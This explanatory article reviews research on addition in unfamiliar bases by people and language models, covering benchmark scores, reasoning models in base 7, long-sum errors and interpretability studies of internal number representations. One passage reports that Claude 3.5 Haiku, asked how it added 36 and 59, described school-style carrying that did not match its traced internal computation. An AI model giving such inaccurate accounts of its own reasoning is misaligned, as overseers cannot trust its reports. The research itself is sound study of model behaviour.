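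At first the trainees added much as young children do. For 12 + 37, Cordelia started at 37 and counted up through 40, 41 and 42 until she reached 51. Claire added 2 to 37 to get 41, then 10 to get 51. For 51 − 22, a third trainee added 1 to 51 to make 52, subtracted 30 to reach 22, and then took the extra 1 from 30 to get 27. The same approach works for 47 + 36, where you count 57, 67, 77 to add 30, then 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 to add 6.

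Nobody could do this by repeating memorised decimal answers. But the trainees had help from an instructor and each other, and Roy reports their reasoning, not their speed or error rates. Other classroom studies also concentrate on explanation. *Multiplication by 10 base-5* (Fasteen, Melhuish and Thanheiser, 2015) describes trainees who moved from a rule about joining digits to an explanation based on place value.

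### Decimal facts and understanding

None of these experiments timed the same adults on ordinary digits in both base 8 and base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that people do worse in base 9 when hurried, but not necessarily when they have time. That is plausible, but without such a comparison it remains largely untested. Roy's class at least shows that adults can reason well in base 8 when they have hours to get used to it.

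People can rely on decimal facts and still understand numbers. When someone adding 7 and 6 in base 8 says "thirteen, so five and carry one", they recall the thirteen from memory, but they have to understand what a base is to know what to do with it. After enough practice, the same person might recall the answer directly as 15 and make fewer mistakes, without understanding numbers any better. Familiarity can also affect speed within base 10. Basque number words are built on twenties, so 35 is "twenty-fifteen". Göbel and colleagues report that Basque speakers were faster than Spanish speakers on sums that fit this pattern, such as 20 + 15.

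People may not represent exact numbers independently of base 10. In one model that Göbel and colleagues describe, the mind converts every numeral into an abstract code made up of powers of ten, so 1989 becomes one thousand, nine hundreds, eight tens and nine ones. In another, people have an approximate sense of quantity, along with number words and strings of digits. The approximate sense can't reliably distinguish 69 from 70, so exact addition depends on the words and digits, which for most people are decimal. Psychologists have rarely tested how either model applies to someone who uses several bases. If either model is right, though, we shouldn't require a language model to represent exact quantities independently of notation before we grant that it understands numbers as people do.

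But lack of practice doesn't explain every human error. The undergraduates who thought that the 2 in 2A meant two tens had presumably added in base 10 for years without difficulty. Their mistakes in base 16 revealed a gap in their understanding of place value that base 10 had hidden. A person who knows that the column is worth sixteen but drops a carry has made an error of performance rather than competence. Herman and colleagues identified the misconceptions by interviewing students and looking for consistent patterns across questions, which they could not have seen in a single error rate.

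## How well do language models add outside base 10?

Accuracy scores are more informative when researchers vary the base, the length of the sums and the help the model gets. Wu and colleagues varied all three in 2023. GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10, but only 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Written steps and solved examples changed these scores greatly, which gives some idea of what GPT-4 was missing.

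### The 2023 test

Earlier tests usually checked whether a model could answer new questions of a familiar kind. This is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web, because its training text may already contain the questions. Wu and colleagues instead wanted to know whether a model could apply a skill to a new version of the task.

The model's answer is the most probable continuation of a prompt that states both the sum and the base. If the model is much less accurate in base 9 than in base 10 on equally hard sums, at least part of what it has learned works only in base 10.

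For each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, they drew 1,000 two-digit sums at random. Because they had excluded sums with the same answer in base 10, a model that ignored the base would score zero in the other four. One prompt told the model that it was a mathematician, that all numbers were in base 11 and that the digits were 0123456789A, and then asked for 59 + 37. (The answer is 95, compared with 96 in base 10.)

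This selection makes the comparison slightly uneven. In bases 8 and 9, the answer differs from the decimal one only if at least one column carries, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have no carries. But GPT-4 made no mistakes in base 10 when it answered immediately, so carrying itself can't have been the problem.

The comprehension check had 200 questions per base, each asking for the number after a given one. Half of the given numbers ended in the highest digit of the base, such as 18 in base 9, so the model had to carry. The other half ended in 0, to catch models that carried when they shouldn't. A model that ignored the base would still get the numbers ending in 0 right, so it would score about 50%.

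### What the four models scored

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4, in a version from March 2023.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, answered at once | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, with written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could evidently count in all five bases. Its worst result on the counting check was in base 9, where it got 20 of the 200 questions wrong. Even if all 20 errors were on questions that required a carry, it got 80% of those questions right, far better than it did on the sums. Misunderstanding the instruction can therefore explain only a small part of its errors on the sums. The check was easier by design, though, because the prompt told the model to count up through the preceding numbers first.

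The gap between counting and adding was even wider for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In base 8, it answered 96.5% of the comprehension questions correctly but only 8.3% of the sums, or 12.6% when it wrote out its steps.

Low scores from the other two models, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM-2, are harder to interpret because both models may have been ignoring the base. A model that did so would get 0% of the base-9 sums and about 50% of the comprehension questions right. When they answered immediately, Claude scored 0.2% and 47.5%, and PaLM-2 scored 2.2% and 53.5%. Both models were at least 98.7% accurate in base 10 when they answered immediately.

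GPT-4's results count against the idea that it reliably used a general column procedure without help, because its accuracy should then have been about the same in every base. It also wasn't only repeating decimal answers, since that would have given it no correct answers outside base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that "reasoning" and "reciting" are not mutually exclusive. On their account, the models have some general ability to add but also rely on habits that work only under the usual conditions.

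The other ten tasks in the study were running code, writing code, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, logic, locating objects in a room, drawing, placing chords on a guitar or ukulele, recalling tunes, judging chess openings and playing the card game SET. GPT-4 did consistently worse when the researchers changed the usual conditions, though it mostly still did better than chance.

### Why was base 8 easier than base 9?

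When they answered immediately, all four models, including GPT-4, did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training text, where bases 8 and 16 are probably more common.

The decimal procedure with correction doesn't predict this pattern, because correcting for carries should be no harder in base 9 than in base 8.

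Recall might account for much of the base-8 score. Base 8 has 56 two-digit numerals, which form 3,136 ordered pairs, and a large model could memorise their sums if enough of them appeared in its training text. The effect of writing out steps fits this explanation. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9, where the model presumably had few answers to recall, but lowered it from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8.

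Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes lowers its accuracy. PaLM-2's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 82.2% in base 10 and from 23.4% to 1.2% in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A model may have memorised the answers without learning how to derive them, and so make mistakes when it has to write out the derivation. Or the request may lead it to treat an easy question as a hard one.

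They also gave GPT-4 longer sums, with written steps. Its accuracy on two, three and four digits was as follows.

| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the slower fall in base-10 accuracy to memorisation, because a memorised answer is no harder to give when the sum is longer. This explanation can't be right for whole sums, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen most of them. More plausibly, GPT-4 had a fairly reliable procedure for base 10 that drew on memorised single-digit sums. The base-10 scores also look steadier than they are because they start close to 100%. The error rate rose about ninefold, from 1.8% to 16.6%.

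GPT-4 did quite well on two-digit sums in base 16, but its accuracy on four-digit sums was almost as low as in base 11. If familiarity with base 16 had given it a sound procedure for addition, its advantage over base 11 should have carried over to longer sums.

### Solved examples and addition facts

GPT-4 did much better when the prompt included demonstrations. These were sums in the same format as the question, worked out column by column with statements such as 5 + 8 = 12 in base 11. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums.

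| Demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single demonstration raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 almost to its accuracy in base 10. One two-digit example contains only two column sums, so it can't have taught GPT-4 the base-8 addition table. GPT-4 must already have known most of the table, and the example probably showed it how to set out the steps. Its 60.2% accuracy without an example therefore understated what it could do.

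GPT-4 improved more gradually in base 9, as we'd expect if it was also learning addition facts it lacked. If we leave out zero and ignore order, 20 pairs of digits have a sum that is written differently in base 9 than in base 10. Sixteen demonstrations contain 32 column sums, so they could have supplied many of those 20 facts directly.

One demonstration lowered GPT-4's accuracy in bases 11 and 16, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be because these bases use letters as digits. They also doubt that more demonstrations would close the remaining gap, because the gains were levelling off. That conclusion is reasonable for base 9, where going from eight demonstrations to 16 raised accuracy only from 85.8% to 88.4%. It is less convincing for base 11, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.9% and might have kept rising.

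In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) give better evidence about the missing facts. They used sums in bases 9, 11 and 16 from the same dataset. A "rule" here is an intermediate step that a model can reuse in other problems, such as the sum of two particular digits. They examined GPT-4's base-16 mistakes by hand and found that wrong rules accounted for 81% of them.

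Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the model works through training sums, stating each rule as it uses it. A program records how often each rule appears and how often the final answer is right when it does. Rules that meet a minimum for both go into a library. In the second stage, the prompt includes this library and examples that show the model how to look up a rule instead of producing one from memory. The model generates the rules itself, and the only feedback is whether its final answers to the training sums were right.

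The training sums all had two digits, while the test sums had two, three or four. GPT-4 had five solved examples in each of the two conditions below.

| Test sums | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Base 9, two digits | 75.0 | 86.1 |
| Base 9, four digits | 42.3 | 65.4 |
| Base 11, two digits | 52.8 | 88.9 |
| Base 11, four digits | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Base 16, two digits | 83.3 | 100.0 |
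| Base 16, four digits | 61.5 | 84.6 |
| Average, including three digits | 57.4 | 78.4 |

Each of these percentages except the average comes from only a few dozen sums, so small differences mean little. But the average gain of 21 points is large, and it held for sums longer than any in the training set. GPT-4 could evidently apply single-digit facts within a longer column procedure. Since the library came from GPT-4's own output, the model must also have produced the correct facts often enough for the program to pick them out, which means it had some knowledge of the addition tables, though an unreliable one.

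An adult who understands place value but hasn't memorised the base-9 table would benefit similarly from a written copy. Even with the table, GPT-4 still got about a third of the four-digit sums wrong in base 9 and over half in base 11. Some of these errors may come from looking up the wrong rule, since Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 had trouble finding rules in a long, unsorted list, so they had to arrange the rules in labelled groups.

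GPT-3.5 gained much less. Its average rose from 20.8% to 24.1% with a library of its own rules, and to 23.7% with GPT-4's library. So a model also needs to use the rules it is given, which GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't do.

The same experiments partly reproduce the original scores. With written steps but no solved examples, a later version of GPT-4 got 30.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9 and 72.2% in base 16, not far from the 38.6% and 74.0% in the earlier test. But in base 11 it scored only 22.2%, compared with 56.5% earlier. The two teams used different settings, and Zhu and colleagues used far fewer sums, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, each score applies only to the version of the model tested.

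### Reasoning models in base 7

Newer models write long chains of reasoning, which should help with unfamiliar bases because the model can work through each carry and check the result. Two studies from 2026 tested such models in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6.

In May 2026, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues showed in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that a model may have this ability and not use it. They reused the 2023 prompt with small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek had trained these small models on solutions from two larger ones, one that tended to go straight to the answer and one that tended to check and revise its work, so the small models learned both styles.

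On base-7 sums, the small models mostly went straight to the answer. Nguyen and colleagues then forced the models to begin their reasoning with "Okay", which tends to prompt more checking. This raised accuracy by up to 60%.

One example is 66 + 50 in base 7. In the right column, 6 + 0 is 6. In the next column, 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four ones, so the answer is 146. A model with eight billion parameters, given no set way to start, correctly found the 6, the 4 and the carried 1, but then gave the answer as 116.

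The model's answer, 116, is the base-10 sum. Only the second column carries, so correcting it for base 7 means adding (10 − 7) × 10 = 30, which gives 146. The model had worked out all the digits it needed but still wrote the familiar decimal result. A single response can't show how common this is, but in this case the error didn't come from failing to understand the carry.

When its reasoning began with "Okay", the same model converted the numerals to decimal, added 48 and 35 to get 83, and converted the result back. It then checked this answer by adding the original numerals column by column, and noted that both methods gave 146. A person adding in a base they haven't practised has the same two methods available.

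More checking doesn't always help. A smaller model in the study answered Athens when asked for the capital of Greece if its reasoning began with "The", but if it began with "Okay", the model reconsidered its answer at length and settled on Thessaloniki. A model's score on base-7 sums therefore depends partly on which reasoning style it happens to start in, as well as on whether it can add in base 7.

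In October, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a larger comparison, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* It tested eight open-weight reasoning models (anyone can download their parameters). Four were small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Two were Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 4 and 30 billion, and two were GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion.

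The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10. Each combination of base, operation and length had 50 problems, and each model attempted every problem 32 separate times. The base-7 addition prompt listed the digits and stated the rule for carrying. Each attempt could use at most 10,240 tokens.

Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts. On average, 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. These results don't isolate the effect of the base, because the operation changes too. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes ten column sums, while multiplying them by the usual school method takes 100 single-digit products, which then have to be added.

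The token limit also affected the results. An average attempt at base-7 multiplication used 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition. In the most demanding conditions, the average reached the 10,240-token limit, so virtually every attempt there must have hit it. Some of the failures may have happened only because the model ran out of tokens.

Base-7 addition gives a more useful comparison with the earlier tests. On three-digit sums, the smallest model got 8% right on the first attempt but solved 98% within 32 attempts. Guessing can't explain this, because the sum of two three-digit base-7 numbers can take nearly 600 values, so 32 random guesses would include the right one only about 5% of the time.

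A simple calculation shows what might be going on. If the model had an 8% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would solve 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%, within 32 attempts. The actual figure is close to that. So the first-attempt score probably doesn't mean that the model could do 8% of the sums and was incapable of the rest. It could do nearly all of them, but seldom on any given attempt. (This is a generous way to measure ability, because a user would still have to work out which of the 32 answers was right.)

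Other low scores were closer to a real limit. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with seven or more digits, even with 32 attempts at each. The model with seven billion parameters left 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved, but 74% of four-digit ones. The model with 14 billion parameters got 14% of six-digit base-7 multiplications right on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that first-attempt accuracy alone doesn't show whether a low score reflects such a limit or the model could succeed with more attempts.

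All eight models date from 2025. Stronger AI systems have since proved major open theorems, so the eight models' scores are not the limit of what AI can do.

### Long sums in base 10

The leading models of 2025 still made many mistakes when adding long decimal numbers, although comparisons between bases usually assume that models have mastered base 10. That assumption is fair for two-digit numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs of numbers one to 100 digits long. They used 100 pairs for each length and asked for only the answer.

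When they couldn't run code, all the models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but none was reliable at every length.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The other is a carrying mistake, in which the model carries when a column adds up to nine or fails to carry when it adds up to ten. For example, it might answer 39 instead of 29 for 10 + 19.

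Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, with one or two left over at the end unless the length is a multiple of three, and it was more accurate when none were left over. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models receive each digit separately and usually shifted a number by one place. Errors like these come from how the model receives the numerals and wouldn't tell us much about whether it understands quantities. They are also unlikely to explain GPT-4's trouble with two-digit sums in base 9, where there are few ways to misalign the digits.

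The carrying mistakes look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple model in which each borderline column has the same probability p of going wrong, whatever happens in the others. With n such columns, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A sum with 15 borderline columns comes out right 86% of the time if p is 1%, but only 46% of the time if p is 5%. For sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, which typically had about 75 digits, the researchers counted how many of these columns each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3, a smaller Google model. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted in the last borderline column.

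Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add. The models' performance was unreliable, but the pattern of errors shows that they were doing more than recalling answers. No training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of all 50-digit sums, and a system that followed the column procedure but occasionally made a carrying mistake would produce much the same errors. Determining whether the models actually follow such a procedure requires examining their internal computations, because the errors alone are not enough evidence.

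Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, and its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. The same approach would work in base 9. Python's int("27", 9) returns 25, so a model can leave the conversion and the addition to the computer, and needs only a few more lines to write the total in base 9.

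## What does a language model compute when it adds?

Most research on the internal activity of language models during addition covers base 10 and open-weight models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading chatbots. On short sums, these models compute the remainders of the sum after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, along with a rough estimate of its size. They don't look up the whole answer or follow the column procedure taught in schools. Two other studies are closer to the question of unfamiliar bases, one using months of the year and the other using sums whose answers are all one too high.

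### Numbers as positions on circles

You can find the last digit of a sum on a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9 and 36° apart. A number's position depends only on its last digit, so 47 sits at 7 × 36°, or 252°, and 36 sits at 6 × 36°, or 216°. Adding the angles gives 468°, which is a full turn plus 108°, the position of 3. The sum is 83, which does end in 3. Because a full turn brings you back to the start, you don't have to subtract ten.

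In a network, a pair of internal values can act as the coordinates of a point on such a circle. On a circle with period T, the number n has the position

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

so two numbers that differ by T share a position. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported them in two small open-weight models, GPT-J and Phi-2, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Later studies also found longer periods, such as 100. On each circle, the positions of 47 and 36 add up to the position of 83.

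| Period of the circle | Position of 47 | Position of 36 | Position of the sum, 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 (13 less a full turn) |
| 100 | 47 | 36 | 83 |

A circle with period 100 would in principle be enough for every sum below 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an explainer from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that the smaller circles make up for the imprecision of the large one. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the large circle, so a little noise could turn 83 into 82 or 84. On the circle with period 2, 82 and 84 are on the opposite side from 83.

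These periods suit base 10. The remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine a number's last decimal digit, but not its last digit in base 8 or base 9. For base 8, the useful circle has eight marks, 45° apart. In the base-8 sum 47 + 36 = 105, the last digits 7 and 6 sit at 315° and 270°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 225°, which is the mark for 5, the last digit of the answer. A circle whose period changed with the base would therefore be good evidence that the model uses a general column procedure.

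### Separate decimal digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva first examined the errors of Meta's Llama 3 8B. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model added quantities with some noise, its answers should usually be off by a small amount.

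The model's accuracy at comparing numbers also doesn't fit a simple sense of size. Levy and Geva asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. The model was right 94% of the time when the units differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, although numbers that differ in the hundreds are much further apart.

They then trained probes to read each digit of a number as a position on a circle, and repeated this for every base from 2 to 14. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits of new numbers 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was about 20% or less, although it was higher in base 5. A probe that read the whole number as a position on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

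A number's decimal digits determine its base-9 digits, so the information was there in principle. But a simple probe couldn't read it, as the definition of a world model requires. Tokenization can't fully explain the decimal layout, because the results were almost the same for Mistral, which receives each digit separately, and Llama, which has a single token for each number up to 999. Levy and Geva also report that the probes worked on number words without further training.

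To test whether the model uses these circles, researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved its representation of one digit halfway round the circle. Moving the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. The answer changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and was close in about half. The same kind of edit to a representation of the number's overall size worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably has other representations of the same number or had passed on some of the information before the edit.

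Levy and Geva think that storing a number's digits separately protects it against noise. If a network stored 120 as a single quantity, an error of 1% could turn it into 121. The same error in each digit would be too small to change any of them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) extends the idea of separate digits from storing numbers to adding them. It identifies different groups of components for different digit positions and uses interventions to confirm that these groups affect the answer.

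### One procedure or many rules of thumb?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line that tracks a number's size. They call the combination a helix because a point that moves along a line as it goes round a circle traces that shape. Describing a number this way takes nine values, one for the line and two for each of the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

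They studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. In GPT-J, they traced the calculation through the layers:

1. The network represents each number as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
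4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal activity for that number with the nine-value helix description of the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied over the complete activity for the right number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

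They suspect that the neurons compute the rotation with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so Levy and Geva's comparison of many bases is better evidence that the structure is decimal.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how single neurons contribute to arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to different features, such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but many of them together make it more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised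 answers.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do arithmetic well, and 91% of these matched a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had relevant neurons, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

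In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model could get the right answer without explicitly carrying a 1. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

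The lookup table's entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, a citation gave volume 36 of a journal whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore reuses what it has learned about last digits, which it couldn't do with only a list of memorised sums.

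Despite their different names, these accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to one part of the circle with period 10 is active for every number with a certain last digit, so on its own it looks like a rule of thumb. A neuron that responds to part of the line, or of a large circle, is active for a range of numbers. In every account except Levy and Geva's, the model combines precise information about remainders with rough information about size. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of a more complicated mechanism.

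The accounts still conflict on whether a model adds last digits by rotating around a circle or by using a lookup table. A rotation would work for any two positions on the circle, whereas a table needs an entry for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. Both methods give the same answers, and nobody in these studies observed the rotation directly. The accounts also differ on how the model represents tens. If it has a separate circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 share a position on that circle and 29 is a full step away. On a circle with period 100, 29 and 30 are next to each other. A model may well have both a tens-digit circle and a period-100 circle.

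### Carrying in longer sums

A rough estimate of the total can replace carrying in a two-digit sum, but not in a ten-digit one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. At each digit of the answer, probes could recover the total of the digits in that column and the carry from the columns to its right. The probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one.

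The carry seems to be a continuous amount that the model then rounds down. Take the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the amount coming from the right is 1.4 + 0.11, or 1.51, and the carry is 1. In general, if r₁, r₂ and so on are the totals of the columns to the right, starting with the nearest, the amount is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

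and the carry is the whole-number part of Φ. Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of Φ contains noise. Noise rarely matters when Φ is 1.51, but it can easily push 0.98 past 1. The model's errors were indeed concentrated near whole numbers. This would also explain why Bie and colleagues found so many mistakes in larger models when a column added up to nine or ten.

So a model can do something much like column addition, with column totals and carries. But the formula divides by ten at every step, and Wen and colleagues tested only decimal sums. In base 8 the model would have to divide by eight instead, and we don't know whether it could.

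### Six months after August

Months are a convenient substitute for an unfamiliar base because they start again after twelve. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 is 14, or one twelve and two, so six months after August is February. Finding the month is like finding the last digit of a sum in base 12. The obvious method for a network would be to move around a circle of twelve points, and Llama-3.1-8B does represent the months in a circle when it reads their names.

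But the model doesn't use that circle to add. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, the model's answer in this second test was the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and was never a month.

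The features were also decimal. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition for every period from 1 to 150 and reliably recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same circular features appeared when the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours, even though these repeat every 12, 7 and 24. Editing the features generally changed the answer as expected. For example, if the model is asked which month comes four months after March, changing the encoded sum from 7 to 6 should change its answer from July to June. However, for these edits to work, the researchers had to make the features about ten times as strong as normal, so they may not fully control the answer.

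Much of the calculation took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron belonged to a group with one period, and the neurons in a group together indicated the right position on the circle for that period. The calculation was therefore more orderly than a set of unrelated rules, at least in this layer of this model.

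This is better evidence of an internal model of numbers than a correct answer to 6 + 8 would be, because 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer. February alone doesn't identify 14, because 2 and 26 would also give February. The model never writes down this intermediate result, but experimenters can change the answer by changing it.

The second step, turning the sum into a month, was less reliable. With offsets of up to 12 months, the model answered 82% of month questions correctly, and most of its errors came when it had to go past December. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity still gave the correct sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time, so the model often added correctly but failed to convert the sum. It also couldn't do explicit remainder problems with 7, 12 or 24, which suggests that its conversions are specific to weekdays, months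 and hours, unlike a general column procedure.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the same model to add months more accurately. Its accuracy on offsets of up to 95 months rose from 36.3% to 71.9% after training on correct answers for sums up to 24. The decimal circles became much clearer, while circles with other periods hardly changed, so the model improved its existing method, which uses decimal addition, and didn't develop a separate circle for twelve. However, the training changed only a small set of added parameters, which may favour improving an existing method over learning a new one.

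They also trained the model without showing it any correct months, by moving its decimal circles closer to their ideal shape. This raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the clearer circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Training must have changed something else that affects accuracy, which is a good reason not to treat the circles as the whole mechanism.

### From off-by-one sums to base 8

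Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, come closest to testing the decimal procedure with correction. They showed models examples whose answers were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked a question such as 3 + 3, where following the pattern gives 7. All six models could do this to some extent, and did better with more examples.

Google's Gemma-2 9B answered 86% of these questions correctly when given 16 demonstrations. Ye and colleagues identified six attention heads that carry the extra 1 from the demonstrations to the new sum. They then replaced the output of these heads with the output the same heads produced on a prompt with ordinary sums. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

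Each of the six heads contributes part of the off-by-one step. If x is the ordinary answer, one head makes x + 1 more likely, and another makes all digits above x more likely. Other heads with smaller effects make x or x − 1 less likely. Ye and colleagues' full account of the step includes some further heads and reproduces about 78% of the effect they wanted to explain.

The researchers next gave Gemma demonstrations in base 8, such as 25 + 16 = 43. Disabling the same six heads greatly reduced its accuracy and increased the number of decimal answers. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the early layers find the decimal sum and the late layers use these heads to adjust it when necessary, but they did not observe this directly.

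To examine the errors, they divided two-digit sums into three groups according to the total of the units column, and gave the model 100 prompts from each group, with 32 demonstrations in each prompt. The table shows how often Gemma kept or changed the digits of the decimal sum. (The counts in the last row add up to only 97.)

| Total of units column | Example | Decimal sum | Answer in base 8 | Kept both digits | Changed only the last | Changed only the first | Changed both |
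|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 (correct) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 (correct) |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83 | 14 (correct) | 0 | 0 |

Gemma usually wrote the decimal sum, which is right only in the first of the three groups. In the other two, it made the right correction only about 15% of the time. With the six heads disabled, it wrote the decimal sum for all 300 prompts.

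Ye and colleagues treat the second and third groups as separate cases, but adding 2 to the decimal sum gives the correct answer in both. The same heads help the model add 2 when the answer in every demonstration is two too high. But Gemma mostly failed to learn, from the base-8 demonstrations, when to add 2. Ye and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models seemed to treat base-8 addition as adding 22 to the decimal sum, which is correct only when both columns carry.

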